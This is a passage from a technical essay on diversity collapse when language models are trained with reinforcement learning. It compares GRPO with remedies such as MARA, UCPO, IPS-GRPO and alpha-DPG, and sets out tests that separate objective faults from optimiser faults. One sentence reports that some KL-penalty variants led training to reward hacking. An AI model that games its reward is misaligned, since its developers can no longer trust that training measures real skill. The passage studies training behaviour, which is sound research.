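On MATH-500, GRPO did better on a single attempt, but power sampling had the higher pass@k for every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. Two groups have since found the same pattern with faster samplers. Azizi and colleagues measured a pass@16 of about 98% for power sampling, against a plateau near 90% for GRPO. Ji and colleagues also found that GRPO repeated its final answers more often, with a duplicate rate of 83.3% against 62.5%. The difference in duplicate rates is weak evidence about the methods, because all correct answers to a problem are duplicates of each other, so the extra variety must be among wrong answers.

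The replications are good evidence that the sampling result is real. They are much weaker evidence about GRPO in general, because all three comparisons used the same model family and benchmark, and their GRPO models seem to come from a single earlier project.

The power distribution isn't GRPO's target, so we can't conclude from it that GRPO's target was varied and that its optimiser lost the variety. In the running example, with α at 4, the power distribution gives A 96.7%, B 0.4% and C 2.9%. Its ratio of A to B is 256 to one, while the target for right-or-wrong rewards keeps that ratio at four to one. A GRPO run could therefore match the power distribution perfectly even if its optimiser had caused a severe collapse.

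The comparison does show that high accuracy on one attempt and wide coverage over many are compatible, starting from the same base model. But Karan and Du estimate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so sixteen of its answers take about as many tokens as 141 ordinary ones. They also acknowledge that Markov chains can take exponentially long to converge, so some of the variety may come from chains that had not reached the power distribution. Azizi and colleagues report that two quite different samplers produce closely matching pass@k curves, which makes this less likely.

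A newer result makes the contrast with GRPO look less general. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the same sampler on Qwen3 base models, using problems from the AIME mathematics competition:

| Problems and model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 4B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, 8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
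| AIME 2025, 4B | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, 8B | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling clearly beat ordinary sampling in only one row, and there it did no better than greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The gain in that row was ten more correct answers out of 240 attempts (30 problems with eight attempts each). Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of responses that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text can be highly probable under a language model, so this problem may come from the target as much as from the sampler.

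On MATH-500, power sampling raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling. The gain is smaller than Karan and Du's partly because the baseline here already used a temperature of 0.6. For the 4B model, pass@8 was 80.0% with power sampling and 81.6% without it. GRPO reached 84.4% on a single attempt and 94.7% on pass@16, so it had better coverage than power sampling in this experiment. Whether GRPO lowers pass@k therefore depends on the model, the training run and the size of k.

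Zhang and colleagues combined the two models and found better evidence that raising accuracy need not reduce coverage. Their decoder takes the GRPO model's preferred token wherever it differs from the base model's, at about 4% of positions, and samples from the base model everywhere else. On 120 AIME problems it scored 18.4% on one attempt, close to GRPO's 19.3%, and its pass@256 was 67.5% against GRPO's 61.4%. Like power sampling, though, this decoder has no known relation to the target of the GRPO run.

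A much more direct test was available for the mathematics problems in all these studies. A checker could already identify the base model's correct answers, and sorting both these and the GRPO model's correct answers by solution method would have compared the trained policy with its own target.

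## Experiments that change the target and experiments that keep it

Most papers on diversity collapse propose a remedy, and many treat its success as evidence about the cause. If a new method recovers lost modes while keeping the same target distribution, the old method was failing to reach that target. But if it changes the target, the recovery has several possible explanations.

### MARA's reward rule

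GX-Chen and colleagues designed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) to make every good answer equally likely under the target. It changes the rewards in each batch of sampled answers:

1. Count an answer as good if its reward is at least some threshold τ.
2. Among the good answers in the batch, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace each good answer's reward with R(z) + β·log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ).
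4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

The bonus in step 3 exactly cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor. In the running example, with β at 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1.139. The target then gives A and B 50% each. The split would still be even if a reward model scored B at 0.6, as long as τ was at most 0.6, because the rule ignores differences in reward above the threshold.

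MARA gives accepted strings equal probability, so a method that can be worded in more ways gets a larger share. If method A has 1,000 wordings and method B has three, MARA's target gives A 99.7% of the probability, and the effective number of methods falls from 1.65 to 1.02. The problem is worse for long text. A checker that reads only the final number accepts any string of tokens that ends with the correct number, and nearly all such strings are gibberish. MARA's target makes each of them as likely as a proper solution. In practice the policy almost never samples them, so a MARA run that still writes fluent long answers must be far from its target.

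The bonus also works as intended only if the code applies the textbook KL penalty. With the penalty and normalisation that GRPO code typically uses, Vojnovic and Yun's fixed-point formula gives B about 98% of the probability in the running example and A less than 2%, so MARA would have replaced one lopsided distribution with another.

### The one-or-two task

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They trained it with several values of β and several seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which was the more likely answer before training. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. MARA worked with both directions of the KL penalty.

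The rewards were equal, so the ordinary objective's target has the same ratio of 1s to 2s as the untrained model. This makes the result weaker evidence against that objective than it looks. GX-Chen and colleagues do not report the ratio, even in their appendix. Each point on their plots covers roughly 500 answers. If a run gave no 2s in 500 answers, the probability of a 2 was probably below 0.6%. The target would explain this only if the untrained model was more than about 160 times as likely to answer 1 as 2. If the ratio was smaller than that, the ordinary runs became narrower than their target.

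Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, so the others must have settled on 2, the less likely answer under the base model. Those runs are more informative because no positive β gives a target that prefers 2, so the objective cannot have caused their collapse. They look much more like the collapses onto arbitrary outputs that sampling noise produced in Lochab and colleagues' 20-output experiment.

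### Chat answers and molecules

For a task with graded rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using a learned reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. They then sampled ten answers to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model:

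| Model | Test reward | Word-sequence diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did not improve semantic diversity, measured as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. Semantic diversity stayed below the untrained model's level in every run. The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the gain in that count from MARA with reverse KL is within the noise. The gain with forward KL is larger and probably real.

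There was also very little collapse to correct, since the number of distinct answers barely fell under GRPO and RLOO. At a low β, reward gaps of whole points would give a target that repeats nearly the same answer every time, and these models' answers were much more varied than that. Their targets may well have been narrow, but training stopped long before the models reached them.

The third test was drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and the reward combines predicted binding with ease of synthesis. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method for this task, and allowed each run 10,000 reward evaluations. On the main task, the number of unique molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but a measure of how many structurally different groups the molecules covered fell from 67 to 59.

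These gains depend on sigma, REINVENT's weight on the reward. On a harder version of the task that allows only one type of chemical reaction, MARA found 1,235 molecules scoring above 0.85 and REINVENT found 1,098 at the default sigma. Doubling sigma raised REINVENT's count to 1,488, more than MARA found at any of the three settings tested. The molecule results are therefore weak evidence that a narrow target limited REINVENT.

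### UCPO: a new objective with a different update

Lochab and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their starting objective was indifferent to how the policy divided probability among correct answers. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), adds a preference:

log Z − τ·KL(u‖q)

Here Z is the probability of a correct answer, q is the policy's distribution over correct answers, u is the uniform distribution over them, and τ is the weight on uniformity. The unique optimal policy always answers correctly and gives every correct answer the same probability. If each string counts as a separate answer, this policy is uniform over correct strings, like MARA's target.

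The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the best pass@64 among the five other diversity methods that Lochab and colleagues tested.

| Model | GRPO pass@1 | UCPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@64 | UCPO pass@64 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
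| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 72.4% |

UCPO clearly beat GRPO on pass@64, but it beat the best alternative by less than a point each time. For both 7B models, the best alternative was to add an entropy-based bonus to the advantages, and this bonus doesn't specify any distribution over correct answers. UCPO's largest single gain over GRPO, 13 points on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to four problems out of 30.

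UCPO did better on a more direct measure, the share of equations in a correct solution that appear in none of the others. This share averaged 0.215 for UCPO, 0.182 for GRPO and 0.181 for the entropy-based bonus.

These results may not be due to the new target, because the training code doesn't optimise the objective directly. It keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to the correct answers in a group and shifts some of it towards the less probable ones. Lochab and colleagues treat this as equivalent to their objective, but the two differ in a model with one logit per method.

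In the group of five As, one B and two Cs, with τ at 0.5, B's advantage rises from 0.58 to 1.06 and each A's falls to 0.48. The five As' advantages still total 2.4, more than twice B's, so A's logit rises more. In general, the shortcut slows the average drift towards the more common of two correct answers by a factor of about 1 − τ, but does not reverse it. The exact gradient of the stated objective would move this policy towards equal shares.

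So UCPO may preserve diversity by slowing the rich-get-richer drift, even if the policy never moves towards the uniform target. If so, its success would be evidence about the optimiser.

### IPS-GRPO: dividing the reward by frequency

In IPS-GRPO (inverse probability scaling), Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group, with a floor on the frequency to avoid extreme values. In the same group of eight, each A's reward becomes 1.6 and B's becomes 8. The GRPO advantages calculated from these rewards are −0.17 for each A, +2.54 for B and −0.85 for each C. A common correct answer can therefore lose probability, which never happens under UCPO's reallocation.

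At the fixed point, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. A and B get 50% each if their rewards are equal, or 62.5% and 37.5% if B scores 0.6. These probabilities are much less sensitive to reward gaps than those in the textbook target, which depend exponentially on reward, but small rewards for many wrong answers can add up to most of the probability. If each of 100 wrong outcomes scored 0.1, together they would get 83%, and the two correct ones would share the rest.

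IPS-GRPO also changes the divergence that training minimises. Dividing the reward by an outcome's probability cancels the factor that makes rare outcomes receive small updates. The average update then becomes the gradient of Σ R(o)·log p(o), summed over outcomes o, and maximising that sum minimises the forward KL from the reward-proportional target to the policy. Because the method changes both the target and the divergence, its results cannot be attributed to either change alone.

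Those results are large. HypoSpace is a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, all of them known. The table gives the share of valid solutions that each trained model found:

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The result for causal graphs comes from the best of the 15 combinations of group size and frequency floor that Sinha and colleagues tried. The worst scored 17.6%, barely above GRPO. The comparison omits the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether GRPO training lost valid solutions or the model never produced them. Both methods used a KL penalty, so if all valid solutions scored the same, GRPO's target kept them in the same proportions as the untrained model. Checking whether GRPO fell short of that target would require samples from the untrained model.

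On the molecule tasks, IPS-GRPO raised the number of unique molecules scoring above 0.85 from 418 to 1,580. GX-Chen and colleagues found 1,614 using unmodified REINVENT, with reward functions from the same earlier study and the same budget of 10,000 evaluations. Most of IPS-GRPO's apparent gain on this task may therefore come from a weak baseline.

### A fixed target and a range of divergences

The Lean experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues came much closer to isolating the optimiser. Their method, α-DPG, keeps the filtered reference model, p, as its target, and a setting called α varies the divergence, from forward KL at 0 to almost reverse KL just below 1. The policy samples an answer and receives

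(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10

Wrong answers get −1, and a correct answer that already has its target probability gets 0. A correct answer that is too rare gets a positive score, whose size depends heavily on α. The table gives the score for an answer 100 times rarer than it should be:

| α | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (99 without the cap) |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.047 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 |

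The uncapped score exactly makes up for how rarely the policy samples the answer at α = 0, but makes up for almost none of it at α = 0.999. For α close to 1, the score is approximately the ordinary right-or-wrong reward minus a constant, with a KL penalty of β = 1 − α. So training barely enforces the target's mix of correct answers at the reverse end of the range, where α is close to 1.

Kruszewski and colleagues sorted their 200 test problems by how often each model proved them in 256 attempts. A problem is "easy" for a model if the model proves it in at least 80% of attempts.

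| Training | Problems that became easy | Problems no longer solved | Problems newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 81 | 24 | 3 |
| α = 0.999 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| α = 0.25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 34 | 3 | 4 |

On one problem, the unpenalised GRPO model wrote the same proof all 16 times. Chance will account for a few of the hard problems lost or gained, since a model can easily miss a rare proof in 256 attempts.

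The cleanest comparison is between the two α rows, which share a target. Unpenalised GRPO has no unique one.

Kruszewski and colleagues blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity, but their run with β = 0.1 lost only three problems, the same number as the run at α = 0.25. If the code applied the stated penalty, the β = 0.1 run minimised reverse KL to a target with the same mix of correct proofs. This suggests that how strongly training pulls the model towards the target matters at least as much as the direction of the KL divergence.

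### How both sides of the dispute can be right

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible model reaches the same optimum whichever direction of KL it minimises, but Kruszewski and colleagues found large differences between divergences. Both can be right if training stops before reaching the minimum.

Suppose the target gives A 80% and B 20%, but the policy has collapsed onto A. The policy has one logit per answer, so it can represent the target exactly. The table shows how fast exact gradient descent on each divergence would bring the log-ratio of A to B back towards its target value:

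| B's current probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.064 |
| 0.01% | 0.40 | 0.0016 |

Both updates stop only at an 80–20 split, as GX-Chen and colleagues predict. But when B makes up only one answer in 10,000, forward KL restores it about 250 times faster than reverse KL does. A short run could therefore recover B under forward KL but show no visible recovery under reverse KL. Multiplying the reverse-KL gradient by a small β, as the usual objective does, slows recovery further.

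The calculation does not depend on a limit to what the model can represent, so the Lean results do not show that such a limit caused the loss. Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing this by starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model keeps more diversity than one trained at a high α throughout, the path of training matters. If both models end with the same coverage, Kruszewski and colleagues would attribute the loss to the best fit available within the restricted family. This second inference is less certain, because diversity can also drift away after α has risen when the target is weakly enforced.

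Other work varies the KL penalty towards the reference model. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, lists forward KL and other divergences among the ways to loosen that penalty. It reports that they can improve pass@k but often make training unstable, leading to reward hacking or lower pass@1. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, changing the penalty also changes the target, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the direction of the KL.

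### FlowRL and DMPO

FlowRL (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the methods based on generative flow networks, which learn to produce outcomes with probability proportional to their rewards. According to Sinha and colleagues, these methods replace the usual objective with conditions on how probability flows towards each outcome. FlowRL therefore changes both the target and the training loss at once.

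In Sinha and colleagues' tests, FlowRL collapsed much as GRPO did. On a grid with several equally good regions, it put most of its probability on one of them. On HypoSpace, it found 12.8% of valid causal graphs, 26.9% of 3D structures and 10.7% of Boolean programs, beating GRPO only on Boolean programs, and only slightly. If FlowRL's loss targeted a reward-proportional distribution, then the target was diverse and the optimiser caused these collapses. But the results come from a competing method's paper, where FlowRL was only a baseline, so they may reflect poor tuning.

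DMPO, the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, samples a group of answers to each prompt, builds a target distribution over them in proportion to their rewards, and fits the policy to that target by minimising an approximate forward KL. This also changes both the target and the divergence. A mode missing from the sampled group is missing from that group's target, so DMPO can protect a rare mode only while the policy still produces it.

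*Beyond Mode Collapse* tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems with many feasible solutions. DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality on the text version, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on the version with images, compared with 38.4%. Better solutions are consistent with wider exploration, but these scores do not measure how many kinds of solution the model kept.

| Method | Target | How training approaches it |
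|---|---|---|
| MARA | Equal probability for every good answer | Usual policy gradient |
| UCPO | Equal probability for every correct answer | Advantage shifted towards rarer correct answers |
| IPS-GRPO | Proportional to reward | Forward KL, through rescaled rewards |
| FlowRL | Proportional to reward | Flow-based loss |
| DMPO | Proportional to reward within the sampled group | Approximate forward KL |
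| α-DPG | Reference model without its wrong answers | Any divergence from forward to nearly reverse KL |

### What a successful fix proves

Extra reward for a rare answer can offset a fault in the optimiser, so a reward change that restores diversity doesn't show that the old reward was the problem.

In the running example with equal rewards, the target keeps A and B at four to one, but ordinary softmax updates push their probabilities further apart. At the start of training, the policy still equals the reference model, so the KL penalty is zero, and a bonus of about 0.52 for B would exactly stop that drift. A developer who added it might well stop training with a substantial share of both answers and wrongly conclude that the old objective had been too narrow, when its target already included both. With β at 0.1, the new target gives B 98% of the probability, so the bonus would have preserved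 both answers only because the run stopped early.

MARA's bonus is much smaller than that. With β at 0.1, it reduces the initial drift by about a quarter, from 0.11 to 0.08, and with β at 0.001 it has almost no effect on it. But normalisation can still allow MARA to offset drift at low β. Suppose a group contains seven As and one B, all correct. Ordinary GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. With MARA's bonus, however small, dividing by the standard deviation gives B an advantage of +2.65 and each A −0.38. A change to the reward that hardly alters the objective can therefore produce a strong corrective update in groups that previously gave no learning signal.

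Better evidence would come from changing the target by known amounts. If the target controls the outcome, rewards set for a 70–30 split should produce about 70–30, and rewards set for 30–70 should reverse it. A bonus that only offsets drift would not be expected to reproduce those proportions, and its effect would change with the learning rate and the stopping time. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the preferred mode switched at the predicted β in their 100-output simulation. Diversity also improved in their language-model experiments, but they did not test a range of intended proportions there.

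Success with a fixed target is easier to interpret, but greater diversity alone doesn't show that the optimiser caused the original loss. A policy can look more varied because it has learned less, and the run at α = 0.25 made far fewer problems easy than the run at α = 0.999. The new policy's mix of correct answers also has to be closer to the target's. Kruszewski and colleagues' measurements of coverage and of the variety of lemmas and proof steps make that likely, but a direct comparison with the starting model's correct proofs would settle it.

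## A test sequence for a real training run

Suppose a run starts from the running example's reference model, with β = 0.1, and ends up answering A 99% of the time and B 1%. Six tests can help explain why B nearly disappeared. The first two distinguish a loss caused by the objective from one caused by the optimiser, and they often need no new training. The other four use new runs to locate the part of training at fault. They are also the fallback when nobody can estimate the target, as often happens with graded rewards at low β.

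"Target" here means the fixed point of the update that the code really makes, which the researcher should derive before starting.

### Predict the ratios first

The researcher fixes the partition and writes down the expected mix of methods before labelling any of the trained model's answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, the expected mix is the one among the reference model's correct answers, here 80 to 20. With graded rewards, it comes from applying the pairwise formula to whole methods. Without a KL penalty, there is no predicted mix. The trained model's mix will be close to the prediction if the objective caused the diversity loss, and narrower if the optimiser did.

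Two hundred correct answers from each model are plenty for a gap this large. The reference model would give about 40 Bs, which puts B's true share between 15% and 26% with 95% confidence. The trained model would give about two Bs, which puts the share between 0.1% and 3.6%.

Labelling errors can make a collapse look much milder than it is. If an automatic judge mislabels 10% of the answers that use each method, a true share of 1% looks like 11%, while a true share of 20% looks like 26%. Hand-labelling a few hundred answers gives the error rate e, and the corrected share is then (observed share − e)/(1 − 2e).

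Pooling answers across prompts can hide a collapse. If training pushes half the prompts to A and the other half to B, the pooled mix is 50 to 50, even though each prompt has only one method left. It is safer to compute the effective number of methods for each prompt and then average. The prompts should also come from the training set, to rule out poor generalisation as the cause.

### Compare objective values

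If some other policy scores higher on the objective than the trained model, training failed to maximise the objective. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this kind of check the optimisation verification test. In one example, a speech recogniser is given a recording of "I love machine learning" but outputs "I love robots". The developer compares the system's scores for the two sentences. If the correct sentence scores higher, the search algorithm failed to find it. Otherwise the scoring function is at fault. Ng recommends repeating this for every error in a development set, because improving the search helps little if it causes only 5% of the errors.

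Ng also applies the test to reinforcement learning, using the example of a program that lands a helicopter worse than a human pilot does. The developer checks whether the reward function gives the human's landing a higher score. The human's landing only has to be better than the program's, not the best possible.

Translation researchers make the same distinction. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, defines a search error as a failure to find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as the model assigning a higher probability to a worse translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated the two by searching exhaustively. Their algorithm drops any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far, because adding a word can only lower a translation's probability.

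The test used 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. Beam search, the usual approximate method, produced good translations even though it missed the highest-scoring one 57.7% of the time when it kept ten candidates. Exact search always found the highest-scoring output, but that output was so often empty that BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 to 2.1. Beam search's errors had been hiding an error in the model's scoring. A team that improves its optimiser while its target is narrow could likewise find that its results get worse.

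For lost diversity, the comparison has to be between whole policies, because A and B both score 1 as individual answers and, under Ng's rule, a tie counts as a fault in the scoring function. A policy's J is the average of R − β·log(π/π_ref) over its own answers. This formula does not include the constant Z, so the comparison still works for graded rewards at low β. The diverse candidate could be an earlier checkpoint of the same run or a model trained with another method. With right-or-wrong rewards, it could also be the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out, whose J is 1 + β·log p, where p is the reference model's success rate.

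The next table compares a candidate that splits 80 to 20 with the trained policy at 99 to 1.

| Objective | J at 80–20 | J at 99–1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B score 1, β = 0.1 | 0.971 | 0.953 | The optimiser failed |
| B scores 0.6, β = 0.1 | 0.891 | 0.949 | The objective favours the narrower policy |
| A and B score 1, β = 0 | 1 | 1 | The objective is indifferent |
| B scores 0.9, β = 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.952 | Inconclusive |

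The first row is the run in question, so the optimiser caused the diversity loss. The gap of 0.018 equals β times the trained policy's divergence of 0.18 from the target.

In the last row, the diverse candidate scores slightly lower than the trained policy, but the target there is about 92 to 8 and scores 0.958. The trained policy has lost most of the B in that target. A lower score for one candidate therefore shows only that the optimiser did not miss a better solution in that candidate, so a researcher should try several candidates with different mixes.

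A higher J for the diverse candidate can also mislead. Suppose B scores 0.6 and the trained policy gives A 90% of the time and the wrong answer 10%. The trained policy's J is 0.873, below the diverse candidate's 0.891. The optimiser failed to avoid errors, but better training would still leave B with less than 0.5%. The two policies should have similar success rates before the comparison is used as evidence about diversity.

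The gap of 0.018 would not be visible on a reward curve because it comes entirely from the penalty. The trained policy is always right and the target is right 99.998% of the time, so the reward alone slightly favours the collapsed policy. A plot of J might not show the gap either. If the log-ratio between policy and reference varies between long answers with a standard deviation of 5, estimating J to within 0.006 takes about 7,000 answers. Computing the KL term from the shares of each method avoids this problem, and also leaves out the penalty for lost wordings.

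### Start at the target

Starting a run from a diverse policy shows whether training can preserve that diversity. The researcher samples the reference model, keeps the correct answers, and fine-tunes a copy of the network on them until its mix of methods matches the target. The researcher then trains that copy with the original recipe for at least as many updates as the first run took to lose B. The penalty must still use the original reference model, because replacing it would change the target.

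With equal rewards and a sound optimiser, the policy should stay at 80 to 20. If B disappears while J falls, the optimiser cannot stay at the target even when it starts there. If B disappears while J rises, the real target is narrower than the researcher thought. For example, if B actually scored 0.6, losing it would raise J from 0.891 to 0.949. If B disappears and J stays flat, the objective does not favour either keeping B or losing it.

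A result in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the prediction more precise. The paper studies distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that once the two models are identical, the sampled gradient of the reverse KL is zero for every batch, because it weights each answer by the log of the ratio between two equal probabilities. The gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's samples is zero only on average, so individual batches keep changing the student.

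A reinforcement learning run with the K1 penalty in the reward and a group baseline should likewise stay at the target if it starts exactly there. In practice it will start slightly off, because the preparation step is supervised fine-tuning. Large batches and a falling learning rate bring the starting point closer to the target. GRPO's normalisation magnifies any remaining difference, so some movement under GRPO is not evidence of a wrong target.

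If the policy stays at the target distribution, training can preserve that distribution but may still fail to reach it from the usual starting point.

### Repeat over seeds

The repeated runs should start from the same checkpoint and differ only in prompt order and sampling seed. If the surviving method changes from seed to seed, sampling noise determined which one survived, as in the 20-output experiment where Lochab and colleagues gave three correct answers equal starting probability.

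When the same method survives in every run, there are more possible causes. The target may favour it, or it may have been more likely under the starting policy. The updates could also be biased, for instance towards shorter answers. The result could even be luck, since two evenly matched methods give the same winner in five runs one time in 16. If the weaker method wins one run in ten, a researcher needs 22 seeds for a 90% chance of seeing it win at least once. Testing more prompts in each run is a poor substitute for more seeds, because all the prompts share the same weights and may all shift towards the same method.

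Starting runs on both sides of the target separates most of these causes. One run starts with A making up 95% of the correct answers and another with A making up 40%. Both use the original reference model in the penalty.

| Cause | Start at 95–5 | Start at 40–60 |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Moves to 80–20 | Moves to 80–20 |
| Head start | Collapses to A | Collapses to B |
| Bias towards A in the updates | Collapses to A | Collapses to A |

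If neither run moves much, the penalty is probably too weak to matter within the training budget.

The starting checkpoint seems to matter in large models. The same RLVR method had opposite effects on the Think and Instruct lines of Olmo 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* suggests that Think's diversity was already at its minimum and the model had room to explore, while Instruct still had diversity to lose. Repeating either run with different seeds would not have revealed the effect of the starting checkpoint.

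### Sweep β and look for a crossover

When correct answers earn equal rewards, a rise in diversity with β is evidence that the optimiser caused the diversity loss, because β then changes only how strongly training enforces the mix of those answers. Many people would take the same result as evidence against the objective.

Unequal rewards allow a more demanding test. Suppose a reward model scores A at 0.9 and B, the rarer method, at 1. The pairwise formula then predicts a crossover at β = 0.1/log 4, or about 0.072:

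| β | B's predicted share of the two |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.072 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 97% |

If the target determines the outcome, trained models should follow this curve from any starting point. If A's head start determines it, A will still lead at a β of 0.05, and perhaps at 0.02. If noise causes the collapse, repeated runs at the same β should have different winners.

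The sweep has two main confounds. Runs with a small β take longer to settle, so stopping every run after the same number of steps can move the apparent crossover or hide it. Also, if the code applies a different penalty from the stated one, the sweep follows a different curve.

GX-Chen and colleagues saw the predicted crossover only in their 100-output simulation. In their one-or-two task for a language model, both answers earned the same reward, so there was no crossover to observe.

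Raising the ordinary penalty also leaves more probability on wrong answers, which makes a sweep harder to interpret. Huang, Yan and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty that applies only to the distribution over correct answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy under this penalty always answers correctly and keeps the reference model's distribution over correct answers, whatever the coefficient. Sweeping the coefficient therefore changes how strongly the penalty is enforced without changing the target distribution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO. A conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the distribution over correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and accuracy was consistently higher. They measured preservation by the entropy of whole answers, so it isn't clear how many solution methods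 either model kept.

### Change the optimiser and leave the objective alone

The last test varies group size, step size and training length. Larger groups reduce sampling noise, so if noise caused the collapse, they should preserve more of B, and which mode wins should depend less on the seed. If the cause is the rich-get-richer drift of softmax updates, larger groups will make little difference, because the drift occurs even with exact gradients. If the target is narrow, better optimisation brings the policy closer to it and B stays rare.

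These comparisons should be between runs with the same success rate, not the same number of steps. A small step size can seem to preserve diversity just because the model has learned less.

Huang, Yan and colleagues compared training with and without the noise-reducing baselines of GRPO and similar algorithms. Entropy fell less with the baselines, although final rewards were similar. This is decent evidence that noise is a cause of diversity loss. But they measured entropy over all answers, which also falls when a model makes fewer errors.

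They also prove that noise can lower entropy on average even when the expected update is zero, if entropy is a concave function of the weights along the possible updates. As a control, a researcher could replace the rewards with coin flips that ignore the answer. The expected update is then close to zero and every policy is equally good, so a loss of diversity can only come from the noise or from a bias in the code.

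*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest large-scale evidence on training length. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set, with eight answers per problem. The table shows what happened after epoch 5.

| | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the training problems | 68.7% | 77.1% |
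| Pass@1 on two other benchmarks | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 on the same two benchmarks | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs brought almost no improvement on new problems and reduced coverage by nearly five points. Training length alone can't identify the cause, because a longer run loses more variety whether it is drifting or approaching a narrow target. A narrow target is unlikely here because the objective was the success rate, which scores all correct answers equally. Poor generalisation could still explain the loss, since the benchmarks were separate from the training problems.

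Chen and colleagues also restricted the updates to problems on which all eight answers were wrong. Pass@256 then rose above the untrained model's on hard benchmarks. When they trained only on problems with higher success rates, pass@256 fell, and it fell further as the success rate rose. Filtering problems changes which ones count towards the objective as well as how training proceeds, so this experiment doesn't test the optimiser alone.

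Pass@256 can also miss a loss of diversity here. As Chen and colleagues point out, a problem that the model solves on one attempt in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so the model can lose several methods before the score falls.

### The verdict on the 99-to-one policy

In the running example, the first two tests point to the optimiser as the cause of the diversity loss, and the size of the loss gives some evidence about which part of the optimiser is responsible. With exact softmax updates and a penalty of 0.1 applied as stated, the ratio of A to B rises from four to one to a peak of between eight and nine to one, when the policy is wrong on about 2.5% of attempts. The penalty then pulls the ratio back towards four to one. Ordinary drift therefore cannot explain a ratio of 99 to one at this β.

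The remaining possible causes are a penalty that the code weakens, sampling noise, and updates from other prompts. The code is the easiest to check. If the recipe divides rewards by their standard deviation but doesn't divide the penalty, the researcher can remove that division and rerun. If B is still missing, the researcher can then raise the group size from eight to 64. B's return would suggest sampling noise, especially if the original recipe gives different winners under different seeds. If B doesn't return, training on this prompt alone shows whether updates from other prompts were responsible.

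At a β of 0.001 the verdict would be different, since drift alone could produce 99 to one without any fault in the code.

### What researchers have already run

| Test | Toy policies | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratios | GX-Chen and colleagues, 100 outputs | Lee and colleagues counted approaches before and after training |
| Objective values | Dymetman, 27 possible sequences | Stahlberg and Byrne, for translation search |
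| Start at the target | Dymetman, starting from a solution at moderate β | Apparently none |
| Seeds | Lochab and colleagues, 20 outputs | GX-Chen and colleagues, the one-or-two task |
| Predicted crossover in β | GX-Chen and colleagues, five values | Apparently none |
| Optimiser settings | Sinha and colleagues, entropy bonus on a grid | Chen and colleagues; Huang, Yan and colleagues |

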